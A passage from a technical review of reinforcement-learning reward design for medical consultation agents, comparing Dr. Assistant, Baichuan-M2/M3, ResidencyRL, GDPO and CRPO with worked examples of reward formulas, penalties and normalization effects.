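Questions to the patient are harder to check because a record rarely shows what the doctor asked. In *Dr. Assistant*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used clinical guidelines to build a reference to check questions against. Their model, developed at Baidu, advises physicians on what to ask next.

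Language models and physicians turned the guidelines into 11 structured summaries that cover about 60 diseases. Each summary links a main symptom to the evidence worth collecting and the diseases to consider. Two language models, playing physician and patient, then used the summaries to write example consultations with 36,688 turns in total. Every physician turn contains six pieces of reasoning, such as the possible diagnoses and the information still needed, followed by the question.

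During reinforcement learning, the reward for one turn is

R = weighted sum of seven similarity scores − λ × n.

An LLM judge compares the agent's turn with the reference turn and gives seven similarity scores, each from 0 to 10. Six are for the reasoning and one is for the question. n is the number of diagnoses and items of information that do not appear in the guideline summary, and λ sets the penalty for each.

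In Wendi's case, the reference turn might be a question about the name of her blood pressure pill. An agent that asks the same thing would score close to 10 for the question, and one that asks about her diet would score much lower. An agent that also suggested a dental abscess would lose λ if the summary for lip swelling did not list that diagnosis.

Giving every turn its own target nearly removes the credit-assignment problem. But a sensible question loses marks if it differs from the reference, and so does a correct diagnosis if the summary omits it. The agent also continues consultations that other models wrote, so during training it does not have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier questions.

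Guo and colleagues tested the agent in live dialogue with simulated patients, using 242 profiles. After five rounds, its list of possible diagnoses had a recall of 0.507, compared with 0.475 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best commercial model in the comparison. This is a good result for a model with 14 billion parameters, and suggests that training on single turns can help in dialogues of several turns. But recall is a lenient measure, because adding diseases to the list can never lower it, and the study reports precision only for reference.

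### Scoring fragments of a dialogue

Baichuan-M2, which Lai and colleagues compared with Doctor-R1, learned to question patients without a fixed reference for each turn. The model talks to a simulated patient based on an anonymized case (*Baichuan-M2*, 2025). After each round, the system passes a slice of the dialogue so far to a rubrics generator, a second model that writes scoring criteria for that point in the conversation. An LLM judge then scores the model's next reply against those criteria.

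The training algorithm is a modified version of GRPO, which compares several replies to the same slice. Because the replies share a history, any difference in their scores comes from the replies or from inconsistent judging. Unlike standard GRPO, the modified version does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so it does not magnify trivial differences between nearly identical replies.

Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for unwanted behaviour. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on the next model, prints the formula:

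score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose Wendi has just mentioned a blood pressure pill. The generator might write three criteria: asks for the pill's name (+8), explains why the name matters (+4), and repeats a question she has already answered (−6). An agent that asks for the name without explaining why scores (8 + 6) / 18 = 0.78. If it also asks about itching again, it scores (8 − 6 + 6) / 18 = 0.44.

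The method depends on the quality of the generated criteria. In a check of 100 cases, they agreed 92.7% of the time with criteria that medical experts had selected. However, GPT-4.1 did the comparing, and it counted two criteria as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. Two criteria about diagnostic accuracy could therefore count as consistent even if their requirements differed.

Baichuan uses fragments mainly because simulated patients are unreliable over long conversations. They sometimes repeat themselves, talk for too long or switch roles with the doctor. These faults accumulate, so Baichuan discards incoherent passages and trains on the rest. Short segments also give frequent feedback and make training more stable.

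*Baichuan-M2* describes this as an interim step towards training on complete dialogues. The stated plan is to use full sessions to improve the model's "goal consistency and cross-turn planning", which suggests that its developers think fragments do not teach those skills well.

The model did well on HealthBench, where Baichuan reports a score of 34.7 on the hard cases. At the time, only GPT-5 had also passed 32. *Baichuan-M3* reports an overall score of 60.1, almost twice the 33.16 that Lai and colleagues report for the same model on a sample of 500 cases. Neither score is a proper test of fragment training, because HealthBench grades a reply to an existing conversation, which is much like the fragment task, and Baichuan published no version of the model trained without fragments.

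### Four stages in sequence

Baichuan-M3, a 235-billion-parameter model, handles the whole consultation in four stages: it questions the patient, lists possible diagnoses, chooses tests and names the final diagnosis. After each stage, the system adds the model's work to the context, followed by an instruction for the next stage. The model therefore chooses tests based on a history it took itself, which DiagAgent never does.

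Each stage has its own reward, but *Baichuan-M3* does not print the four formulas. ScanBench, a test that Baichuan built around the same workflow, gives an idea of what a good result means at each stage:

| Stage | What ScanBench measures |
|---|---|
| Questioning | Coverage of a checklist with about 29 items per case |
| Possible diagnoses | No separate score |
| Tests | F1 with extra weight on recall of essential tests |
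| Final diagnosis | Match with the correct code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases |

After each stage, a verifier scores the agent's work, and only work that reaches a threshold enters the training pool for the next stage. This quality gate prevents the agent from learning to guess on poor evidence. If the agent never found out the name of Wendi's pill, for instance, a strict gate would stop it from practising a diagnosis on that history.

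But a doctor also needs to notice late in a consultation that something is missing, and to go back and ask. The gate removes many of the cases where an agent could practise this. The fixed order limits the agent further, because the system tells it when to start each new stage instead of letting it decide.

The stages are also connected less through their rewards than through their context, because the training objective scores each stage's output against that stage's goals. If inadequate questioning leads to a wrong diagnosis, the error lowers the diagnosis stage's reward. The stages' rewards may overlap somewhat, since *Baichuan-M3* lists diagnostic accuracy among the possible criteria for a complete trajectory.

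### Penalizing one bad question

The long questioning stage still has a credit problem of its own, and Baichuan addresses it with an algorithm called SPAR (Step-Penalized Advantage with Relative baseline). A judge first gives the dialogue a global score. A second check then looks for faults in each exchange, such as repetition or a safety risk. The advantage for an exchange is

A = (γ × global score − group mean) / group standard deviation,

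where γ is 1 for an exchange without faults and smaller for a faulty one. If an exchange has several faults, only the most severe one counts. The mean and standard deviation come from the global scores before any penalties.

The four rollouts of Wendi's case scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In the best one, a sound question keeps its advantage of +1.34. If the agent repeats a question and γ is 0.1, the score for that exchange falls to 0.08 and its advantage to (0.08 − 0.5) / 0.224 = −1.88. A stiffly worded exchange with a γ of 0.9 still has an advantage of +0.98. Training can therefore discourage the repeated question while reinforcing the rest of a good consultation.

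Baichuan compared SPAR with two simpler rewards. GRPO with a single score for the final outcome steadily improved the content of the consultations, but the agent repeated itself more. A repetition penalty on the whole dialogue reduced repetition but made the consultations much less logical. SPAR reduced repetition without making the consultations less logical. GPT-5 graded both qualities on a three-point scale, and Baichuan shows the results only as curves.

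This is the closest that *Baichuan-M3* comes to testing reward scope, and it supports precise feedback on individual exchanges. But the paper does not compare segmented training with training the same base model on the same cases using one reward from the first question to the final diagnosis. Its benchmark results therefore cannot show that dividing the consultation was the better choice.

### How well the staged model performs

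On the 303 cases in ScanBench, Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for tests and 74.4 for diagnosis, and came first in all three. In questioning, it scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-5.2-High, the second-best model, and more than 20 points higher than hospital physicians with at least five years of experience. For questions that identify urgent risks, the model scored 75.8 and the physicians 40.1.

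The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it looks. The questioning score rewards covering a long checklist, and experienced doctors often skip questions whose answers would not change their decision. Baichuan also wrote the test, which follows the same stages as the model's training.

Qiu and colleagues provide an outside comparison by including Baichuan-M3 in their evaluation of DiagAgent. It was slightly better than general models at recommending the next examination but far behind DiagAgent. When the models had to run the whole sequence of tests themselves, Qiu and colleagues found that the leading general models tended to do better than medical models, including the Baichuan series. DiagAgent had the advantage of training on records from the same database, but neither the general models nor the Baichuan models had that training.

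### What each system leaves out

These systems differ in how much of an encounter they train and in whether its parts connect:

| System | What the reward covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DiagAgent | Tests and diagnosis, as one sequence | History-taking, treatment, advice, the record |
| Salus | Test ordering, step by step | Conversation with the patient, treatment, advice, the record |
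| Dr. Assistant | Reasoning and questions, one turn at a time | Treatment, advice, the record |
| Baichuan-M2 | The next reply in a fragment of dialogue | The consultation as a whole |
| Baichuan-M3 | Four linked stages, from questioning to diagnosis | A stage for treatment, advice or the record |

The two Baichuan models had some training in treatment and advice, but separately from the consultation. Baichuan-M2 was trained to explain treatment plans and medicines in answer to separate prompts. For Baichuan-M3, the company trained one expert model for consultations and another for health advice, then trained a single model to imitate both. Neither model was scored on how well a treatment plan it wrote fitted a consultation it had just carried out.

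Liévin and colleagues criticize earlier rewards for covering isolated sub-tasks. This criticism fits DiagAgent and Salus better than Baichuan-M3, because Baichuan-M3's stages at least build on one another.

One of DiagAgent's published failures shows how a missing part can affect a patient. A woman with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy is bleeding and unstable. The agent orders a pregnancy test and a pelvic ultrasound and quickly reaches the right diagnosis, which earns full marks for accuracy. But it does not start resuscitation or alert the surgical team, the two actions physicians weighted most heavily in the scoring criteria they wrote for her case. Qiu and colleagues reply that treatment was outside the agent's task.

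## The case for rewarding the complete encounter

In August 2026, Liévin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research published ResidencyRL, a training method in which the agent's task includes treatment. The agent questions the patient, names the diagnosis, decides how urgently the patient needs care, writes a management plan and files the record. A single reward at the end covers all of this work. An agent that recognized a ruptured ectopic pregnancy but arranged no emergency treatment would lose marks for management, which counts for more in this reward than diagnosis.

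### What a narrower reward may fail to teach

Once Wendi has named her pill, the agent must decide whether to ask more questions or act on what it knows. A judge that scores only the latest message, or only the history, has to guess whether the agent chose well, because that depends largely on the diagnosis and plan that follow. This is why Liévin and colleagues claim that turn-by-turn supervision "cannot teach" an agent when to change stages, how to triage urgent cases or how to reach a diagnosis efficiently.

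A reward for the complete encounter credits early questions for their effect on later work. Suppose the agent asks for the pill's name in one rollout but not in another. The first rollout should score higher on diagnosis, plan and note, and GRPO then reinforces the question along with everything else the agent did in that rollout. If the reward covered only history-taking, the question might count as just one checklist item.

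Mistakes can also spread from one stage to another. In one published comparison, a 64-year-old man reports two spells that morning in which he could not speak properly. This suggests a transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. The base model asks one compound question about his symptoms and ends the conversation. It then writes a note that lists hypertension, diabetes and medicines for both, none of which he had mentioned. The trained agent asks about his conditions, medicines and family history, and its note records his answers. A reward for questioning alone would not have covered the invented details in the base model's note, while a reward for the note alone could have penalized them but would have done little to encourage the missing questions.

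Even so, "cannot teach" is too strong. The sentence is about training on demonstrations or preferences, as Google did with earlier versions of AMIE. Reinforcement learning can score individual turns and still take later results into account. The process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* credits each step with the scores that come after it, and Doctor-R1 receives a final score for the diagnosis. But neither Doctor-R1 nor DiagAgent has to write a management plan or a clinical note at the end, so neither can learn those tasks from its rewards.

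Liévin and colleagues also say that earlier systems covered only "isolated sub-tasks", even when their rewards scored empathy or efficiency. They are describing rival work, and they sometimes understate what it covers. DoctorAgent-RL's reward, for instance, scores the recommendation as well as the diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that Baichuan-M3 links its four stages, but object that each reward still covers only one stage.

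The ResidencyRL paper argues that earlier training consultations were too short. DoctorAgent-RL, Doctor-R1 and DiagAgent trained on consultations of about 12 turns at most, while AMIE's text consultations averaged about 21. ResidencyRL allows up to 60 dialogue turns and eight tool calls. However, the paper compares Baichuan-M3's average of about 21 turns with ResidencyRL's maximum. The median consultation in ResidencyRL's training reached only 23 turns, so the two systems trained on conversations of similar length, if both teams count turns the same way.

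### Patients who hold something back

The agent and the simulated patient both run on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the cases. For each case, the system picks the patient's age, location, personality and willingness to talk, along with one of 81 presenting complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the medical history, the correct diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives, using findings from DDXPlus, a public dataset that links symptoms to diseases. In a separate check, a language model accepts, corrects or rejects the case, and the system removes near-duplicates.

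Gemini 3.1 Pro also scores the consultations. If it is wrong about a disease, it may write the error into a case file and later reward the agent for making the same error.

Training uses three kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Number | Share of training | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine telehealth | 49,870 | 83% | Anything from a textbook illness to several interacting ones |
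| History-taking | 5,000 | 15% | The patient withholds a decisive fact until the agent asks for it specifically |
| Adversarial safety | 2,583 | 2% | The patient may play down an emergency, resist advice or try to manipulate the agent |

The withheld fact in a history-taking case can be a habit or occupation, the details of a medicine, a feature of a symptom, or an exposure. For example, a patient with a severe headache may not mention that it began like a thunderclap, which points to bleeding around the brain rather than a migraine. The case file specifies the question that prompts the patient to reveal the fact, the diagnoses a doctor would consider without it, and how those diagnoses change once the doctor knows it.

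The adversarial cases cover nine kinds of risk, including emergencies, unsafe prescribing, abuse and mental health crises. They have three levels of difficulty, from patients who admit the truth after one direct question to patients who keep up the deception for several turns and admit it only after persistent, empathetic questioning. These cases make up 4.5% of the collection but only 2% of training, so the agent trains on each one less than half as often as on a routine case.

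Even cooperative patients keep their replies to about 50 words, reveal background details only when the agent asks, and answer just the first question if a message contains several. For example, Wendi's agent asks in one message about her allergies and whether anyone in her family has had unexplained swelling. She says that penicillin gives her a rash, and the agent never returns to the question about her family, although a family history of swelling would have made the hereditary swelling disorder on its list more likely.

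After the conversation, the agent uses documentation tools to submit the urgency, main diagnosis, ranked alternatives, management plan and SOAP note. It can also write a plain-language summary for the patient. Wendi's encounter took 16 turns and six tool calls, and the last call ended the encounter.

Liévin and colleagues' agent can include tests in its plan but never receives the results. They stress the move from history-taking to investigation, but the agent only practises deciding to stop asking questions and list the tests. DiagAgent has a narrower task, but it has to interpret each result and decide what to order next.

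### How the reward adds up

The reward for an encounter is

R = primary score − penalties,

where

primary score = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 intake + 1/9 style).

Judges give most of the underlying marks on a scale from 1 to 5, which the system converts to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The primary score therefore runs from 0 to 3. It combines 26 separate marks:

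| Dimension | Weight | What the judge reads, besides the case file | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 3/9 | Plan, urgency, note | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, overall quality, safety |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | Submitted diagnoses | Accuracy and ranking of the possible diagnoses |
| Communication | 1/9 | Transcript, patient summary | Relationship, information gathering, response to emotions |
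| Documentation | 1/9 | Transcript, note, plan | Nine qualities of the note, such as accuracy and consistency |
| Intake | 1/9 | Transcript, diagnosis | Social history, medicines and past illness, symptoms, exposures |
| Style | 1/9 | Transcript | Natural questioning, no repeated questions, a proper conclusion |

Liévin and colleagues divide the marking among eight judge calls, each with its own group of criteria. They want to keep a good impression in one area from hiding a fault in another, as might happen if one call assessed both the agent's tone and its drug doses. The calls can also run in parallel.

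The division has a drawback, because the input to the call that marks management doesn't include the conversation. An agent could guess that Wendi's blood pressure pill was lisinopril, write the right plan, and get full marks from that call. Other parts of the reward might catch the guess, since the documentation call compares the note with the transcript and the agent loses points for inventing clinical information. But the largest dimension checks the plan mainly against the case file, which already contains the drug's name.

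In an invented example, the agent scores 5 for diagnosis, 4 for management, 3 for communication, 5 for documentation, 3 for intake and 4 for style. These marks convert to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. The primary score is then

3 × (2/9 × 1 + 3/9 × 0.75 + 1/9 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.75)) = 2.33.

Raising management from 4 to 5 would add 0.25, while raising communication from 3 to 4 would add only 0.08.

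The penalties can matter much more:

| Fault | Penalty | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing clinical information | 2.0 | All |
| Recommending a harmful or contraindicated action | 3.0 | All |
| Telling the patient the plan intended for the clinician | 2.0 | All |
| Another safety problem | 1.0 | All |
| Missing a critical screening question | 2.0 | Adversarial |
| Taking an action that the case file rules out | 3.0 | Adversarial |
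| Setting the urgency too low | 3.0 | Adversarial |
| Missing a red flag (a warning sign of serious illness) | 3.0 | Adversarial |
| Submitting an action the system cannot read | 0.5 each time | All |
| Failing to end the encounter | 0.5 | All |
| Talking for too long | 0.1 at 30 turns, rising to 1.0 at 40 | All |

If the example encounter is an adversarial case and the agent misses a red flag, a 3-point penalty lowers its reward from 2.33 to −0.67. Even an otherwise perfect encounter would score 0. In a routine case, the 3-point penalty would not apply, but the same omission would lower the ordinary marks and might lose the agent a point for "another safety problem".

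The system caps the total penalty at 3, so once the agent has missed a red flag, also setting the urgency too low adds no further penalty. Liévin and colleagues add the penalties together to punish combinations of errors, but the cap prevents this for the most serious combinations.

The penalty for revealing the plan may explain why Wendi's agent tells her so little at the end of the consultation. The published list of its submissions doesn't include a patient summary either. Telling her so little is reasonable if a clinician reads the plan within minutes, but if the clinician is delayed, Wendi may take another pill. The reward nominally covers the complete encounter, but it discourages the agent from giving some of the advice a patient would expect from a doctor.

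The reward includes a length penalty because without it the agent went through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of asking questions that tested a hypothesis. The penalty is zero until turn 30. It then rises by 0.09 per turn, and a consultation of 35 turns loses 0.55. Each extra turn in this range lowers the reward by slightly more than one more point for communication would raise it.

### What the agent learned first

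The six dimensions improved at different rates. Documentation reached its ceiling almost immediately. Diagnosis and management started high and rose steadily. Intake started weakest and improved fastest, mostly in the first 75 training steps, then levelled off. Communication rose slowly and was still rising when training stopped.

Documentation accounts for nine of the 26 marks and a ninth of the primary score, but it soon lost most of its influence on training. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so once nearly every note was good, the documentation score had little effect on which rollouts training reinforced. The dimensions on which rollouts still differed then had more influence. A dimension's weight in the formula therefore shows how much it contributes to the score, which can be quite different from how much it shapes the agent at a given point in training.

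Intake may have improved quickly because the habits it requires are easy to acquire. An agent can ask almost any patient about work, travel and medicines, but a good response to a frightened patient depends on what that patient has just said. Liévin and colleagues point to the history-taking cases in training, which reward thorough questioning, but they claim only that the improvement coincided with these cases. They did not train a version without the cases to test whether they caused the improvement.

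The median consultation also grew from about 18 turns to 23 by training step 100, while the usual range widened from 13–24 turns to 16–32. The agent did more private reasoning before each message, and an encounter eventually took about 52 steps, including reasoning and tool calls. Liévin and colleagues write that the agent "consistently pushes against" the 30-turn limit, but with a median of 23 turns, most consultations ended well before the penalty began.

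Scores averaged over all the training cases barely reflect the adversarial ones, which are only 2% of the mixture. Murphy and Saenz warn that a better average can hide worse performance in rare cases with serious consequences. That does not seem to have happened with red flags here, since the trained agent missed fewer than the base model did in a separate adversarial test.

### Does one score identify the useful questions?

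The objection to this design is that a single score for a long consultation makes credit assignment harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than in a single-turn task. It describes an "echo trap", in which agents become repetitive because training cannot distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. *Baichuan-M3* likewise lists redundant questions and unstable training among the limitations of GRPO with global rewards, because one local error also penalizes the sound reasoning around it.

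Suppose the agent produces four rollouts of the same adversarial case. Three score 2.33. The fourth is identical except that it misses a red flag, so it scores −0.67. Under the usual GRPO formula, the first three get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Training then discourages every word in the fourth rollout, including its correct diagnosis.

But the same diagnosis also appears in the three good rollouts, where training encourages it. Their advantages of +0.58 each add up to about 1.73, which cancels the discouragement from the fourth rollout. The agent therefore learns mainly from the difference between the rollouts, which is the question the fourth one left out.

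Real rollouts diverge after a few turns and then differ in dozens of ways, most of them unrelated to the score. These accidental differences should average out over many comparisons, but that takes more computation than precise feedback would. Liévin and colleagues do not report how many rollouts they compare for each case.

The signal can be faint. For example, ResidencyRL marks repeated questions as a yes-or-no item within style, so repeating a question lowers the reward by only 0.08, and this reduction applies equally to every word in the consultation. Baichuan's SPAR algorithm instead lowers the advantage of the exchange in which the agent repeated itself.

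Liévin and colleagues never name credit assignment, so their reply is implicit. They argue that practising long, complete encounters teaches an agent when to change stages and how to recover from an unproductive line of questioning. They also say Baichuan gave up this kind of training "for tractability", thereby treating divided rewards as a practical compromise.

Their results show that an agent can learn from one score per encounter. Combining 26 marks into that score probably helps, because two consultations that both reach the right diagnosis can still get different rewards. A pass-or-fail mark, which the survey's estimate assumes, would give both the same reward.

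The only ablation of ResidencyRL compares reinforcement learning with putting five example consultations in the base model's prompt. The best examples raised the base model's management score from 0.825 to 0.843, while ResidencyRL reached 0.927. Reinforcement learning improved the agent more than examples did, but the experiment did not test whether rewards for individual turns or stages would have worked as well on the same cases.

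A later study by an overlapping Google team tests the approach in longer conversations. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a smaller Gemini model on simulated psychiatric interviews, with a language model grading the transcripts. Psychiatrists then played the patients, with no turn limit. The trained agent took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for its base model. Other psychiatrists gave the trained agent the higher overall score in 46 of 60 matched pairs.

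The agent learned to conduct a better interview, but it may not have learned which questions mattered most. It left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews. This result is consistent with a single score encouraging thoroughness without identifying the essential questions. However, the omissions may also reflect how long and difficult psychiatric histories are to take, and Schmidgall and colleagues did not train a version with turn-level rewards for comparison.

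Developers can combine a broad reward with precise credit. According to *AgentOPSD* (2026), the GiGPO algorithm combines an advantage for the whole episode with advantages for single steps, which it estimates by comparing what different rollouts did from the same situation. SPAR also combines the two, but only within Baichuan-M3's questioning stage. A developer could apply the same method to ResidencyRL's reward, so that the plan and the note still count towards the score while a repeated question reduces the credit for that step.

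## Combining several scores into one reward

GRPO compares rollouts by a single number, so a developer who scores several qualities has to combine them, whether the reward covers one turn or the complete encounter. The rule for combining them determines how much of one quality an agent can give up for another and still earn a higher reward. If accuracy counts twice as much as empathy, a rollout that scores 0.1 lower on accuracy but more than 0.2 higher on empathy gets a higher reward, and training reinforces that trade even if the developer didn't intend it.

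### Weighted sums and vetoes

Suppose a judge scores eight qualities from 0 to 1, and a rollout gets 0.1 for safety and 1.0 for the other seven. Its reward is (0.1 + 7) / 8 = 0.89 with equal weights, but −1.0 under a veto like Doctor-R1's.

GRPO would favour an unsafe rollout that averages 0.89 over a safe one that gets 1.0 for safety and 0.7 for everything else, because the safe one averages only 0.74. The developer can give safety more weight, but the weight needed depends on how the rollouts score on the other qualities. If every other quality has a weight of 1, safety needs a weight of more than 2.3 to put this safe rollout ahead, or more than 4.7 if the safe rollout gets only 0.4 for the other qualities. A veto on unsafe rollouts puts the safe one ahead in both cases.

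When all four rollouts for a case are vetoed, the agent learns nothing from that case. Each rollout scores −1.0, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero, even if one rollout was much closer to safe than the others. Such groups should be rare for Doctor-R1, since fewer than 2% of its responses got a negative safety score in testing. But they are most likely on the hardest cases, where the agent most needs to improve.

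A veto also affects groups in which only one rollout fails. If three safe rollouts score 0.89, 0.85 and 0.80 and the fourth scores −1.0, the advantages are +0.63, +0.58, +0.52 and −1.73. Training discourages the unsafe rollout but barely distinguishes the best safe one from the worst. Without the fourth rollout, the other three would have advantages of +1.18, +0.09 and −1.27.

ResidencyRL subtracts a penalty instead of replacing the score. If all four rollouts of an adversarial case miss a red flag, each loses 3 points, but the differences in their other marks remain, so the agent can still learn from that group how to write a better note. It learns nothing about the red flag, though, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shared penalty.

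Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, deal with this by applying the veto after the comparison. Their agent cares for simulated dementia patients. It may have to help a patient take medicine or eat a meal, for example, while the patient is mistaken about the time or about who the caregiver is. The advantage is

A = performance advantage, if the rollout is safe,

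A = −λ, if it is unsafe,

where λ is a fixed positive number. Four unsafe rollouts now get −λ each instead of zero, so training makes all of them less likely. It still can't point to a better alternative, because the group doesn't contain one.

Song and colleagues say that an unsafe rollout always ranks below a safe one. The performance advantage is the sum of five scores, each from −1 to 1, so this is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5. In their ablation, adding the veto alone cut the share of dialogues with a serious safety violation from 7.6% to 2.8%. The score for quality of care fell from 0.74 to 0.72, which they attribute to a more cautious agent.

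### The prices in ResidencyRL's reward

ResidencyRL's weights and penalties share one scale, so they can be read as a price list:

| Change | Effect on the reward | Multiple of the whole communication dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, from worst to best | +0.33 | 1 |
| Diagnosis, from worst to best | +0.67 | 2 |
| Management, from worst to best | +1.00 | 3 |
| A 40-turn conversation | −1.00 | 3 |
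| Inventing clinical information | −2.00 | 6 |
| Missing a red flag in an adversarial case | −3.00 | 9 |

Most doctors would probably agree that a missed emergency matters far more than a cold manner. The length penalty is harder to defend. By turn 33 it reaches 0.37, which is more than the whole communication dimension is worth. A consultation with the worst possible communication that ends at turn 29 scores 0.67 higher than an otherwise equal one with perfect communication that runs to turn 40.

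Liévin and colleagues say they chose the weights to prioritize management and diagnosis, and the length penalty to curb long symptom lists. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they also create a trade-off between kindness and the number of turns, although most training consultations were too short for the agent to face it.

### What normalization hides

The agent doesn't train on these prices directly, because GRPO rescales the total reward within each group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, show what this can hide with a group of two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same. (Liu and colleagues divide by the sample standard deviation. The version in the earlier examples would give −1 and +1 both times.)

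Suppose the two rewards are for a correct diagnosis and an empathetic manner. In a group of two rollouts where one achieves neither, the other gets no more credit for achieving both than for achieving only one.

Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Baichuan-M2's training does, gives the two cases different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues skipped it on a tool-use task with rewards for correctness and format, 0% of the model's test answers followed the format.

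Their own remedy is group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each reward separately before adding them up:

A₁ = (r₁ − group mean of r₁) / group standard deviation of r₁, and likewise for every other reward,

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ,

where the w's are the weights. A last step rescales the results across the training batch, so that adding more rewards does not inflate the advantages. The group with totals of 0 and 2 now gets −1.41 and +1.41, because the better rollout wins on both rewards.

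GDPO also gives more credit for rarer achievements. Suppose that, of four rollouts, one gets the diagnosis right but lacks empathy, two are empathetic but wrong, and one is neither right nor empathetic. With equal weights, the first three have the same total, so GRPO treats them alike. GDPO gives +0.73 to the correct rollout and +0.42 to each of the empathetic ones.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from a group whose totals are all equal, but their example doesn't show this. In it, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Because the second reward is always 1 minus the first, the normalized scores cancel when the rewards are weighted equally, and GDPO's advantages are also zero.

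Normalizing each score separately can also badly distort the trade-off between scores. Suppose three rollouts of Wendi's case correctly identify lisinopril as the cause and score 0.75 for empathy. The fourth identifies an allergy instead and scores 0.83, because the judge gave it one extra point on one of three empathy items. GRPO gives each correct rollout +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Under GDPO with equal weights, the wrong rollout gets −1.73 for diagnosis and +1.73 for empathy, and all four advantages are zero, so an empathy difference that may be only judging noise cancels the penalty for a wrong diagnosis.

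Other methods use a more stable scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) warns that rewards with a large numerical range can outweigh smaller but critical ones. It rescales each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured on a fixed reference set, so the trade-off between rewards does not change from group to group. *ORPG* (2026), which balances helpfulness against safety, subtracts each objective's group mean but applies one common scale to all objectives. In Wendi's case, a common scale would leave the difference in empathy small relative to the difference in diagnosis.

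### Why a saturated dimension stops teaching

If all the rollouts score the same on a dimension, that dimension has no effect under GDPO either. *What to Edit Next* (2026), a study of image-editing suggestions, normalizes five rewards separately and notes that such a dimension "contributes zero".

In *SAW* (2026), a model learned to use software tools with equally weighted rewards. Its correctness score levelled off early and its variation fell to nearly zero, much like ResidencyRL's documentation score, while the format score kept changing. *SAW* adjusts the weights as training progresses, which can shift the emphasis to dimensions that still vary. But if all the rollouts score the same on a dimension, no weight can make that dimension contribute to learning, because the weight multiplies a difference of zero.

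Saturation is harmless if the agent has mastered the skill, but it is a problem if the judge gives full marks to notes that a doctor would still tell apart. Equal scores at the bottom of the scale also provide no training signal, so a reward for asking the name of Wendi's pill has no effect if no rollout asks. Under GDPO, a nearly saturated dimension may be worse than a fully saturated one, because a single stray mark has as much influence as a real difference in another dimension.

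### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. These are some of their results, in percentages:

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
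| | Answers over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure here. But on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, both methods left the models less accurate than before training. The models lost accuracy in becoming much more concise, and GDPO only reduced the loss. In programming, with three rewards, GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers, but the share of tests that the code passed hardly changed.

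With GRPO, lowering the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues explain that when one objective is much easier than another, the model tends to maximize the easier one first, almost regardless of its weight.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is higher than before training, and 12.3% of its answers went over the length limit. With GRPO, the same condition gave an accuracy of 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long.

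A clinical reward could similarly give a bonus for brevity only when the consultation was safe and the diagnosis correct. This would penalize a failure less than a veto would, because the agent would lose the bonus but keep its other scores.

### A large weight on accuracy

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, instead use a large weight to put accuracy first. Their method, clinical-objective relative policy optimization (CRPO), trains a model with three billion parameters to answer medical exam questions accurately, faithfully and comprehensively. The reward is

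R = 10 × accuracy + reasoning + 0.5 × consistency,

where

accuracy = 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise,

reasoning = 1 for putting the analysis and the conclusion in separate labelled sections, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis,

consistency = the share of the response that is on task, which discourages irrelevant text such as a switch to another language.

A wrong answer can earn at most 2 points and a correct one earns at least 10, so good presentation cannot make up for a mistake. But CRPO then normalizes the total as GRPO does. If all five rollouts are correct, or all five are wrong, the weight of 10 has no effect and training reinforces rollouts based only on their presentation.

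The comparison with GRPO used a reward for accuracy and general format only. CRPO raised accuracy from 50.4% to 52.4% on MedQA and from 49.9% to 55.1% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Language models that judged the MedQA answers counted more medical claims per answer that were sound and relevant (9.28 against 6.85) and slightly fewer that were unsupported (1.06 against 1.21).

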